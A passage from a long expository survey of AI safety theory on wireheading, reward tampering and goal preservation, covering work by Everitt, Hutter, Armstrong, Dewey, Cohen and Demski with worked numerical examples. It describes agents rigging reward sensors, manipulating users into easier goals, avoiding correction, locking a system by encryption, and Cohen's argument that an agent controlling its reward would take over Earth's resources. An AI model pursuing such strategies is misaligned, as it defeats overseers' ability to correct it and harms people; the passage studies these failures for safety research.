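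Agent 3 accepts, because only the final function matters to it. Agent 2 weighs what it would lose now, by its present function, against what it would gain at later steps. For example, suppose it normally gets 0.6 per step, but accepting would give it 0 at this step and 1 at every later step. It would lose 0.6 now and gain 0.4 at each later step, so without discounting it accepts if at least two later steps remain. Agent 1 has trouble predicting how the bargain would affect its own later decisions. The two futures look very similar to it except for the screen, so its answer depends on whether what the screen shows affects its utility.

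Heinisch rejected Agent 1 because it plans for opportunities that it predictably won't take, and Agent 3 because it would wirehead whenever it could. That left Agent 2, and Heinisch invited readers to find its flaws. Agent 2 at least resembles people who choose bliss over the power to achieve things, or who follow self-help advice to pick goals that will make them happy. A commenter pointed out that Agent 2 would steer towards big utility functions that are easy to satisfy whenever it could influence which one it got. Heinisch agreed that it would accept the gambit, depending on how many steps remained and how much it would lose as measured by its present utility function.

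Another commenter then proposed a fourth agent, which scores the whole future by its present utility function but predicts each later action from the function it will have by then. Heinisch first thought this was the same as Agent 2, but after correcting the equations wrote, "I am not sure what to do with it, but I like it." This is the realistic agent, which Everitt and colleagues defined four years later. The commenter compared it to a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, that use game theory to deal with each other. In the two-step game, the agent making the first move treats its later self as another player who is certain to send B.

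The fourth agent refuses Heinisch's version of the gambit because the simpleton achieves very little by the agent's present utility function. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* states that a utility-maximising agent would accept, since the bargain gives it the highest possible utility. Both can be right because the fourth agent refuses only when the promised gain comes from changing its utility function. If the chess program really would give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that kept sending the same move, a realistic agent whose utility function is its reward should accept. Schmidhuber similarly allows that a Gödel machine might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, in an environment that rewards endlessly repeating one pleasurable action.

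Only machines that follow the perceived-utility rule will tamper with their measure of success if they can. One commenter thought that none of these equations could help, because any real machine has to compute such a measure and would tamper with it given the chance.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goals. If an agent abandons a goal today, it will take no steps towards that goal tomorrow, but by then it will no longer have the goal. So there is no time at which the agent has a goal and fails to take the means to it.

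A critic on LessWrong answered with a simplified version of one of their own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and has to keep the goal to get one.

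The paper anticipates this objection and answers that abandoning a goal can't make Marian fail at it while she still has it, since the failure comes only afterwards. The critic replied that irrationality consists in not taking the means to one's goal, whether or not the failure has happened yet. This seems right to me, provided that Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue and not merely to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time.

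The dispute is over the proviso. Another commenter wrote the alternatives as two sums, one that scores every future state by the agent's current values, as the realistic agent does, and one that scores each state by the values the agent will have then, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan rejected a comparison with Theorem 14 because the paper doesn't predict that agents will rewrite themselves or gain anything by it. The paper claims only that abandoning its goal doesn't make an agent irrational, and its author accepts that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons.

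Everitt and colleagues' results fit this narrower claim. Theorem 16 shows what follows if an agent values plans realistically, but not that every rational agent must value them that way.

Miller and colleagues defend goal preservation by describing the hedonistic case differently. Suppose an AI has an internal "utilometer" that measures its progress on X, and it finds that it can turn up the reading directly. They conclude that its goal was always a high reading, and that we were wrong to think it was X. On this view, the hedonistic chess agent keeps its goal when it submits the command. This preserves the principle, but the designer still has an agent that doesn't play chess.

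### Agents that settle for nearly the best

No real agent is a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to Theorem 16 if the agent's choices can fall short of the best expected utility by up to a small amount ε. They proved that by step *t*, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

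min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ))

and that this limit is nearly attainable. The reason is the discount. Seen from the start, a loss of δ that begins at step *t* counts for only γ<sup>*t*−1</sup> × δ, and the agent may overlook it if this is below ε. The further away the loss is, the larger it can be.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the permitted loss starts at 0.01 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps. By step 67 it has reached 10, which is all the value the agent could have obtained. At the first step, the chess agent could therefore install a policy that plays well until step 67 and loses every game thereafter, and still be within 0.01 of the best choice. An agent that can't modify itself has to choose again at step 67, and that choice must come within 0.01 of the best it can do from there.

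Other imperfections don't build up in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10. If its probabilities are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Neither limit grows with time, because the agent still rejects any change that looks bad given its almost correct knowledge.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every slightly careless agent will deteriorate severely. The limit also applies to the average loss over what the agent might observe. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of meeting a particular opening, it could completely ruin its play against that opening and its expected loss would still be under 0.01.

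How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care as little about step 67 as it does, they lose almost nothing by their own standards. If they added the discount only to make planning manageable, they could lose nearly everything they wanted in the long run. An agent that knew it was careless might be more reluctant to modify itself, but it could make the same errors when reasoning about this.

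### Changing a goal where others can see it

A perfect optimiser may also have good reason to change its goal. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants Alice to cooperate and promises her a reward if she does. Suppose her cooperation adds 5 to the AI's utility and giving the reward subtracts 2. Once Alice has cooperated, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. She foresees this, so she doesn't cooperate, and the AI gets 0.

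Now suppose the AI first adds a penalty of 3 for breaking a promise to its utility function and lets Alice inspect the code. Paying would then lower its utility by 2 and refusing would lower it by 3, so it will pay. Alice cooperates, and the AI ends up with 5 − 2 = 3 by its original function. A similar change can make a threat credible, and Omohundro had listed this as an exception to goal preservation. An agent might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and reveal this to an opponent, who would then be less likely to attack.

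The AI still follows the rule for realistic agents, since it makes the change because doing so scores higher under its present utility function. Theorem 16 doesn't apply because it assumes that the rest of the world doesn't respond to modifications, and Alice does respond. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to advance its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe.

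The ability to change goals can also make an agent harder to trust. An agent normally keeps its promises partly to protect its reputation. But an AI that had publicly cheated Alice could visibly rewrite itself to be honest and win back the trust of others. It would have less to lose by cheating, so Alice should give its reputation less weight.

The paper predicts that the effect would depend on the competition. An AI much more powerful than everyone around it would have no need to change its goal. One with a few powerful rivals would adapt its goal somewhat. Among many evenly matched AIs that are barely surviving, each would replace almost all of its original goal with one that made the others treat it well, and they would all end up wanting nearly the same things. This last prediction is speculative, since the paper supports it with a short story and an informal argument but no model of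 the competition.

### Agents that are part of their own world

A realistic agent has to predict how it will act after being altered, but AIXI can't represent being altered at all. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* is a LessWrong post about this limitation. One commenter expected that if the output of AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, were connected to its own source code, the agent would be AIXItl for one step and then replace itself with something useless, because it would start without a good model of self-modification.

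Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried to prove such claims. The most direct way to put AIXI inside its own world is to have it treat its actions as part of the sequence it predicts, produced by the same rules as everything else. They call this version joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that it fails.

Wyeth and Hutter's proof uses a simple environment in which the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. They show that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never reliably learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards, given the actions, shrinks towards zero, whereas in ordinary AIXI's model that probability always stays above some fixed positive number. The difference arises because joint AIXI also scores its hypotheses on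 how well they predict its own actions, so a hypothesis that predicts actions well gains weight in predicting rewards too.

The failure is narrower than the informal claims. It requires an uncomputable sequence of actions, which an adversary can choose in the proof. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so the result doesn't settle whether it would behave badly in practice. The result also doesn't show that the agent would damage itself or rewrite its goal. Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities for the next observation so that they add up to exactly 1 partly fixes the problem, because the agent then eventually learns any computable environment without randomness. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

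They see more promise in reflective AIXI, which can treat agents like itself as part of the world it is learning about. But it has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself. Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead.

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent with limited resources. It can't work out what a more powerful version of itself would do, because that would take resources it doesn't yet have. Instead, it records the values it has calculated for its past actions and learns to predict both those values and its observations. It might learn, for instance, that chess programs play better when they search more moves ahead, and infer that more computing power would raise the values of its own actions.

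The agent then takes the action it expects to have the highest calculated value. This rule has the same form as the perceived-utility rule and can create the same problem. If the values come from a model of what people want, and people's wants can change, the agent has an incentive to make people easier to please. Using people's wants as of a fixed date removes this incentive, but if the design also calls for updating the date, the agent may delete that instruction. Hibbard instead has the agent assign a value of 0 to any past action that made people easier to please, so that it learns to expect no value from similar actions. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will generalise correctly from past actions to new ones, and suggests estimating the probability that it will.

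## A delivery drone that does not yet know its goal

Under the true-utility rule, an agent scores outcomes by its current utility function. The rule is ambiguous if the agent is still learning what to value. *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The drone's goal should be to fly to wherever the customer is. It starts by giving the two possible goals equal weight, and it can find out where the customer is by giving up a little utility.

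Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and messaging the customer first subtracts 0.1 because the sandwich gets cold. The drone's current utility function is an even mix of the two possible goals, so a delivery to either place scores 0.5. Asking first lowers the score to 0.4, so the drone doesn't ask, and it goes to the wrong place half the time.

If the drone instead judges each plan by the utility function it will have afterwards, asking scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. When the customer replies "home", the drone will have only the home goal and will achieve it. The post concludes that a drone that learns its goal has to evaluate actions by its future utility function. But the hedonistic chess player also evaluated actions this way, which led it to install "return 1" as its utility function.

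According to the post, this is a roundabout way to deliver a sandwich. A designer could write one utility function that equals 1 when the sandwich reaches the customer, and the drone would then ask questions only to learn facts. Learning a goal is more useful when nobody can write the function, as with making people happy.

### Averaging over possible goals

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed that designers supply an account of what counts as evidence about the utility function, and not the function itself. The agent then values an action by

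V(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × [Σ P(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*h*)]

where *h* runs over the complete histories that might follow, up to some final time, and *u* runs over the candidate utility functions. P(*h* | *a*) comes from the agent's world model, and P(*u* | *h*) is the designer's account of the evidence. In a history where the customer answers "home", the home function gets all the weight. If the drone never asks, each function keeps a weight of one half. Asking therefore scores 0.9 and flying off at once scores 0.5.

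The sum in square brackets gives one number for each history, so it is a utility function, and it doesn't change as the drone learns. We can resolve the ambiguity by taking "the utility function it has now" to mean this whole function, including its instructions about evidence. On that reading, the drone that asks is following the true-utility rule, while the drone that doesn't ask mistakes the even mix for its goal, when the mix is only what those instructions give before any evidence arrives.

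The instructions can still be bad. Suppose the wind is so strong that the drone reaches the home only 60% of the time, though it always reaches the office. The drone can also send a leading question, "Shall I bring it to the office?", to which this customer always replies "yes" without thinking.

| Plan | Scored by the present mix | Scored by the future goal, taking "yes" at face value | Scored by the future goal, ignoring a meaningless "yes" |
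|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the office at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask where the customer is | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask the leading question | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The last two columns both use Dewey's formula and differ only in P(*u* | *h*). If the designer's rule takes every "yes" at face value, the drone can give itself the easier goal. If the rule accounts for the fact that the customer would have said "yes" anyway, the weights stay even and the drone gains nothing from the trick. *Value learners & wireheading* reports Dewey's point that an agent can't deliberately make one of the functions more probable if the probabilities are well behaved. But the designer has to write a rule that keeps them well behaved for every trick the agent might find.

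*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) uses a formula of the same form to value learning processes. It calls a process riggable if the agent can influence what it should expect to learn, and shows that an agent using such a process may choose actions that are certain to be worse for every goal it might have. For example, suppose the drone has a fixed route on which it leaves two sandwiches at the home and eight at the office. An honest question would establish that only sandwiches left at the home count, for a score of 2. The leading question would establish that only those left at the office count, but the delay would spoil one sandwich at each place, for a score of 7. The drone therefore asks the leading question, although the result is worse under both goals.

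Honest learning does better. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility. Decision theorists already had similar guarantees for learning facts.

Dewey's formula also requires the agent to consider every possible history up to the final time, which no real drone could do. If the drone looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, it has a new reason to tamper with itself. *Value learners & wireheading* compares such an agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due just after that. Two years later, the due date will fall within the three years the hedonist cares about, so they will spend the third year worrying about the debt instead of enjoying the money. The hedonist therefore has a reason to stop their later self from looking so far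 ahead.

The post proposes a "magic button" test for value learners, which is whether an AI would expect to gain by pressing a button that rewrites human brains. A straightforward value learner that flags every handwritten 9 in a set of images and learns from people's corrections would expect to gain, because people who approved of everything would be easier to satisfy. To prevent this, the AI could predict its future corrections with a model in which its actions don't affect how its goal gets updated. The model would be false, and the post calls this "a sort of weird doublethink", but the AI would still have a reason to learn. It would want to play unscored practice rounds, for example.

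### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when an agent has a reason to manipulate what it learns about values. In the main example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which goal is right.

If the agent scores its future actions by its present values, asking is worth 1, because half the time it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5, and half the time it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask, repeating the drone's first mistake. If the agent uses its future values, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

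If the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, because it will bake one cake and value nothing else. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and it can get 1.5 by causing three deaths. It therefore avoids the question even though it uses its future values to decide, much as people preserve plausible deniability. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would give something up to have someone confirm that cakes are right.

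An agent that knows what it will be told about its values should already have changed them. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics":

E(P(*u*) after *a*) = P(*u*)

for every candidate function *u* and every action *a*. This is close to van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, applied to values.

The condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without more information, it would make three of the easier thing, which has a one-half chance of being the right goal, so it expects 1.5. A reliable source is about to tell it that the right goal is whichever is harder. If it listens, it will make one of the harder thing and get 1, so it prefers not to listen. The condition still holds, because the probability that cake is right is one half whether or not the agent listens.

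Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as "deaths are easy". If the agent knows that the source would say "cake" when deaths are easy, it must already favour cake in that case, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen. An agent that meets this condition and scores actions by its future values never avoids learning that uses no resources, and wants to learn only to make better decisions. But Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

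Armstrong's alternative is to compensate the agent for changing its goal. When it switches from *u* to *v*, its utility becomes

*v* − E(*v* if it switches) + E(*u* if it doesn't)

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. Suppose it expects 9 from pursuing *v* after a switch and 6 from continuing with *u*. The correction is −3, so it expects 6 either way and has no reason to prevent or encourage the switch. Armstrong proves that it will pursue *u* exactly as if nothing were going to change, and then pursue *v*. The proof assumes that the agent's achievable utility has a limit and that the signal to switch has a tiny chance of failing, which gives "if it doesn't" a meaning.

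Because of this indifference, the agent would sacrifice everything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present goal. A drone that was about to switch from home deliveries to office ones might wreck the office to save a second on a home delivery. The agent also has no particular reason to maintain the machinery that updates its goal, and it might build helpers that lack it.

### Reward as evidence

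Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning keeps the weighted candidates and uses reward as the evidence about them. The principal, the person the agent acts for, looks at the state *s* and sends a reward equal to its utility. The agent receives a reward *r*, which may differ if it has tampered with its sensors. It then discards every candidate function that gives *s* a value other than *r*, and rescales the weights of the rest. If *B* stands for its beliefs about states and rewards and *C* for its beliefs about utility functions, the value of an action is

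V(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *B*(*r* | *s*) × *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) × *u*(*s*)

This formula alone doesn't prevent wireheading. Every remaining function gives the state a value of *r*, so their average is also *r*, and the expression reduces to expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter show the problem with a chess player that is unsure which of two utility functions is right. Both value a neutral result at 0, but the first values losing at −1 and the second at +1. The agent correctly thinks the first is twice as likely. If it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will rule out the first function and value the lost game at 1. It therefore prefers this plan to a neutral result.

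Their solution compares two ways the agent can predict rewards. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the sensor will report *r*, and *C*(*r* | *s*) is the total weight of the functions that give *s* a value of *r*. The agent may take an action only if the two match in every state that might result. After a deliberate loss with a rigged sensor, *B* assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but *C* assigns it 1/3, so the constraint rules out this plan. Losing with an unrigged sensor is allowed but scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result.

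The proof takes two steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) equals *C*(*u*)/*C*(*r* | *s*) if *u* gives *s* the value *r*, and 0 otherwise. Multiply this by *B*(*r* | *s*) and add up over all rewards. If *B* and *C* match, they cancel and leave *C*(*u*). The agent therefore doesn't expect the reward to shift its beliefs about the utility function in either direction.
2. Substituting this into the value formula leaves V(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*). The reward has dropped out, so the agent can't gain by manipulating it.

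The first step gives Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, except that it holds in every state the action might lead to, not just on average. The agent can still learn, because the reward it actually receives will usually change its beliefs.

An agent programmed directly with the final formula and fixed weights would never learn. If it instead updated the weights after each reward and planned with the latest ones, its goal would change slightly at each step. Each version of the agent would then have a reason to stop later versions from learning, perhaps by removing its own ability to learn.

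The theorem covers one action followed by one reward. It assumes that the agent always has a permitted action, and that *B* and *C* match whenever the sensors work properly. To show that the agent will also learn the principal's real utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensors work properly unless the agent tampers with them. The theorem removes the agent's incentive to tamper, but doesn't rule out accidents or interference by someone else. For example, if the result is neutral, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the check because both functions predict a reward of 0.

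A designer also has to make *B* and *C* match. In a small simulation with ten candidate functions, Everitt and Hutter worked out *C* from *B* using two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. An ordinary reinforcement learner always made the sensor report the maximum reward, 3. The constrained agent chose only permitted actions, which under most settings kept the sensor accurate. Everitt and Hutter left open whether the method works when *B* and *C* match only approximately, or over a series of actions.

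Everitt and Hutter expect the same problem in agents that learn goals by watching what people do or asking them for advice, because such agents could manipulate the evidence so that it points to an easier goal. But Emmons et al. (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an assistant may also need to interfere with observations to find out what a person wants, if the person considers only the immediate outcomes of their decisions. This incentive disappears if the person acts optimally or has a way to tell the assistant their preferences.

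### The box and the camera

Past rewards may not be enough to identify the goal. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made this argument in 2022, and The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a short version. In its example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw.

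The agent can test the two explanations by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward will then match the number on the paper, which rules out the explanation that reward depends on the number on the box. From then on, the agent will try to control what the camera sees. It has no false belief about the box or the paper, and it can follow the true-utility rule perfectly with the goal it has learned.

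Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box shows 0.6 at every step while the agent works on improving the world, and drops to 0 for one step if it stops to run the test. If rewards follow the box, the agent loses 0.6 by running the test. If they follow the camera, the agent can write "1" on the paper and leave it up, which gains 0.4 per step, or 400 over 1,000 steps. An agent planning over 1,000 steps should therefore run the test if it thinks the chance that rewards follow the camera is more than about 0.15%. An agent that cared about only one step should run it only if it thinks that chance is above 60%.

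Everitt and Hutter's constraint might not prevent this. If the agent is as unsure whether its goal follows the box or the camera as it is about its rewards, *B* and *C* will make the same predictions about the sheet of paper, and the constraint will allow the test.

Cohen sets out the argument's six assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay written for a prize competition:

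1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at coming up with hypotheses about its environment.
2. It probably weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It probably doesn't start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
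6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the test, and the last two lead to a much worse outcome. Once the agent controls the camera, it can keep making its control slightly more secure, for instance by guarding against asteroids and people. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth and win.

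Some critics reject the first assumption because they doubt that trained agents try to maximise reward. Cohen replies that some tasks require it. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what earns reward and then pursue it. The example shows that a good player must sometimes reason about reward, but not that it must care about reward the rest of the time. Cohen thinks an agent that found pursuing reward useful in games would try it elsewhere and find that it worked there too.

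The second assumption fails for a pessimistic agent that Cohen designed to violate it, and may fail for agents trained to stay close to human behaviour. The third fails for a program that has only ever played chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory for it than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. Cohen expects this difference in simplicity to shrink for agents that need a detailed model of the real world anyway. Short planning horizons undermine the fourth assumption, and the fifth may fail if the designer shuts the agent in a sealed room with its operator until each task ends.

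In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggests holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that the designer would need some signal for "doesn't count", such as a button. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera records when nobody is pressing the button. This is slightly more complicated than the original camera hypothesis, but it still fits all the evidence. Cohen leaves open whether many such complications could make an agent dismiss the camera hypothesis from the start.

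The other host asks why the agent wouldn't just edit its own code, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that editing the code doesn't control what the camera sees. Even an agent that believed its reward was the value in a memory cell would want to stop people from shutting it down, which it would expect them to do the next day if it only changed that value.

The third assumption seems to be the least certain part of the argument, since it depends on which theories a particular agent finds simple. Cohen also thinks the assumptions have a fair chance of failing for many agents, but not for nearly all of them. After adding up generous odds for every route to safety, including laws against such agents, Cohen still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, based on a long series of personal guesses.

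### The easy problem and the hard problem

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski describes a similar ambiguity in an AI that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If it learns from camera images, it may play itself a video of a bridge being built. Its designers can label that as a failure, but they can't anticipate every trick. They do better if the AI learns to classify the states of its world model instead of the images, much as Hibbard's agents score such states. It may then reject a new trick because the trick produces no bridge.

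The theory that building a bridge means "producing one of the situations that people labelled as building a bridge" will always fit the examples at least as well as the intended theory, because a counterexample would have to be a situation that people both did and didn't label as building a bridge. Demski suggests that people could also judge made-up examples, set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The AI would then have to explain its model of the world in terms people could understand, which is itself a difficult problem.

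In what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, an agent has an incentive to hack the system that rewards it. The true-utility rule solves this problem. In the hard problem, the evaluator has to refer to something outside the agent that the agent can manipulate, such as how much a person likes a plan. Yudkowsky's AI, which altered its programmer to want iron atoms, had solved only the easy problem.

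One response is to build an agent that picks each action according to whether people would approve of it, without planning to maximise approval overall. Such an agent has no long-term plan to make people easier to please. But it needs a trustworthy model of human judgment, and it may not compete with agents that plan ahead.

The hard problem can arise even if the designer has fully specified the utility function. Suppose an AI's goal is to do whatever an idealised human society would choose after deliberating under perfect conditions. That definition may determine the answer, but the AI can't work it out exactly, so it is logically uncertain about its own utility function. Similarly, someone can know the definition of pi without knowing its trillionth digit.

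Demski imagines that the society simulates the real world to understand what it is deciding about. The simulation includes a copy of the AI, and the copy can break out and take control of the deliberations. The AI and its copy reason the same way, so if the AI decides to take over, it can infer that the copy will too. The AI's decision therefore leads the society to give it an easier goal.

Demski thinks the AI should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function. This rule resembles both Armstrong's indifference and causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its actions cause. Under evidential decision theory, an agent considers everything its actions are evidence for, including what a copy of it will do. The AI's choice doesn't cause anything to happen in an imaginary society, so a causal agent would see nothing to gain from a takeover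 there.

Demski connects this with what philosophers call direction of fit. If your beliefs don't match the world, you should change your beliefs, but if the world doesn't match your goals, you should change the world. An agent that manipulates the source of its goals instead changes its goals to suit what it can easily get.

Demski suspects this picture is too simple, and the drone's leading question supports his suspicion. The customer's "yes" is an ordinary effect of the drone's message, so a drone that uses causal decision theory will still consider that effect when choosing what to send. To remain indifferent, the drone would have to ignore how its message influences the answer while still learning from the answer.

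## A gridworld agent whose reward function its user can update

In a 2019 paper on reward tampering, revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose user can change its reward function directly, whereas the drone's customer could influence the drone's goal only by answering questions. The agent can also change its own reward function.

### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

The agent lives on a small grid with three rocks, one diamond and a goal area, and it can push the stones around. At each step its reward is

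*R* = θ<sub>diamond</sub> × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ<sub>rock</sub> × (rocks in the goal area)

where each θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the right settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But each setting is also a square on the grid, and its sign flips when the agent steps on it.

If the agent brings only the diamond to the goal area, it earns 1 per step. If it first steps on the rock setting and then brings all four stones, it earns 4, although that outcome would be worth 1 − 3 = −2 under the original settings. An ordinary reinforcement learner therefore flips the setting and fills the goal area with rocks.

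The 2021 revision starts the agent with the wrong settings and adds a square where the user can correct them. The agent should now accept some changes to its goal and avoid others.

In a less game-like hypothetical case from the paper, a program that administers a computer system detects that a variable in memory always matches its reward. It sets the variable to an enormous value, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it.

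### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's choices, diamonds for the quantities it wants to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X can affect Y. A dotted arrow from X into a square means the agent knows X when it makes that choice. The arrows never form a loop.

For the gridworld, write *A*<sub>1</sub> for the agent's first action, *S*<sub>2</sub> for where the stones are afterwards, Θ<sub>2</sub> for the settings afterwards and *R*<sub>2</sub> for the reward. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

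*A*<sub>1</sub> → *S*<sub>2</sub> → *R*<sub>2</sub>

*A*<sub>1</sub> → Θ<sub>2</sub> → *R*<sub>2</sub>

The agent follows the path through *S*<sub>2</sub> when it moves stones, and the path through Θ<sub>2</sub> when it changes the settings.

An agent can have a reason to control something only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to a reward, because the agent can affect only what is downstream of its actions and gains only by affecting what is upstream of a reward. If every path from X to the reward passes through the agent's own later choices, the agent may want X to be informative, but it has no reason to prefer one value of X to another. For example, it might clean a dirty thermometer to get a more accurate reading, but it wouldn't heat the thermometer to raise the reading.

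If the path through Θ<sub>2</sub> is missing, the agent has no reason to tamper with the settings. Even if the path is there, the agent may have no reason to, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another, not by how much or in which direction. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward to every arrangement of stones, the diagram would have the same arrows, but the agent couldn't gain anything by changing the settings. The same would be true if the nearest setting were too far away to reach before the episode ended. A missing path rules out a reason to tamper only if the diagram is accurate, since a designer who overlooks a way for the agent to reach the settings will also leave out the arrow.

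### Scoring the future by today's reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the expected value of

Σ *R*(*S*<sub>*k*</sub>; Θ<sub>*k*</sub>)

where *k* runs over future steps and Θ<sub>*k*</sub> is whatever the settings will be by then. Everitt and colleagues replace this with

Σ *R*(*S*<sub>*k*</sub>; Θ<sub>now</sub>)

Current-reward-function optimisation, an idea credited to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, is the true-utility rule with a reward function in place of the utility function. Using its present reward settings, the agent scores the plan to flip the rock setting and bring everything at −2 per step, and the plan to bring only the diamond at 1. The agent might be better off with different present settings, but its actions cannot affect them because they were fixed before it acted.

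To follow this rule, the agent must be able to evaluate its reward function in situations it has never been in. In the gridworld, the designer can give the agent the formula and tell it which squares hold the settings. Learning to predict rewards isn't enough. If the agent steps on one of those squares by accident a few times, an accurate predictor will learn that doing so increases reward, and the agent will start to plan to do it.

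Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a grid modelled on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the player can push around the words on the board that state the rules. An ordinary learner soon pushed the reward word so that collecting rocks earned reward. The other agent learned one set of estimates for collecting rocks and another for collecting diamonds, and followed whichever set matched the words currently on the board. It left the words alone, and it earned less reward but collected more diamonds than the ordinary learner.

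### Two ways to treat a later change of goal

The agent will choose its next action using the reward settings it has at that time, which may differ from its current ones. It might carry rocks into the goal area until the user corrects it, and then carry them out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways for the agent to plan when this can happen.

A TI-considering agent takes into account that its goal may change. It starts at the last step, works out what it would do there under each possible setting of the reward function, and uses the results to plan the step before, continuing backwards in this way. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will pursue its current goal to the end. The two agents closely resemble the realistic and ignorant chess players, except that here someone else can also change the goal.

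Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent can take a short route to the stones, which leaves ten steps in which the finished goal area earns reward, or a detour, which leaves nine. On one grid, the designer has mistakenly set both the rock and diamond settings to +1, and the user is waiting on the short route to correct the rock setting. On another, the settings are right, but the short route crosses both of these settings, so the agent would then pursue rocks instead of diamonds.

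The TI-considering agent values the routes as follows:

| Grid | Short route | Detour | Choice | Actual value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings, user on the short route | 10 × 1 = 10 | 9 × 4 = 36 | detour | 9 × (−2) = −18 |
| Right settings, both switches on the short route | 10 × (−3) = −30 | 9 × 1 = 9 | detour | 9 |

The TI-ignoring agent values them differently:

| Grid | Short route | Detour | Choice | Actual value to the user |
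|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings, user on the short route | 10 × 4 = 40 | 9 × 4 = 36 | short route | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Right settings, both switches on the short route | 10 × 1 = 10 | 9 × 1 = 9 | short route | 10 × (−3) = −30 |

The TI-considering agent avoids the user for the same reason that it avoids the switches. It predicts that after a correction it will bring only the diamond, and its present settings value that at 1 per step instead of 4. In the diagram, its reason lies on the path

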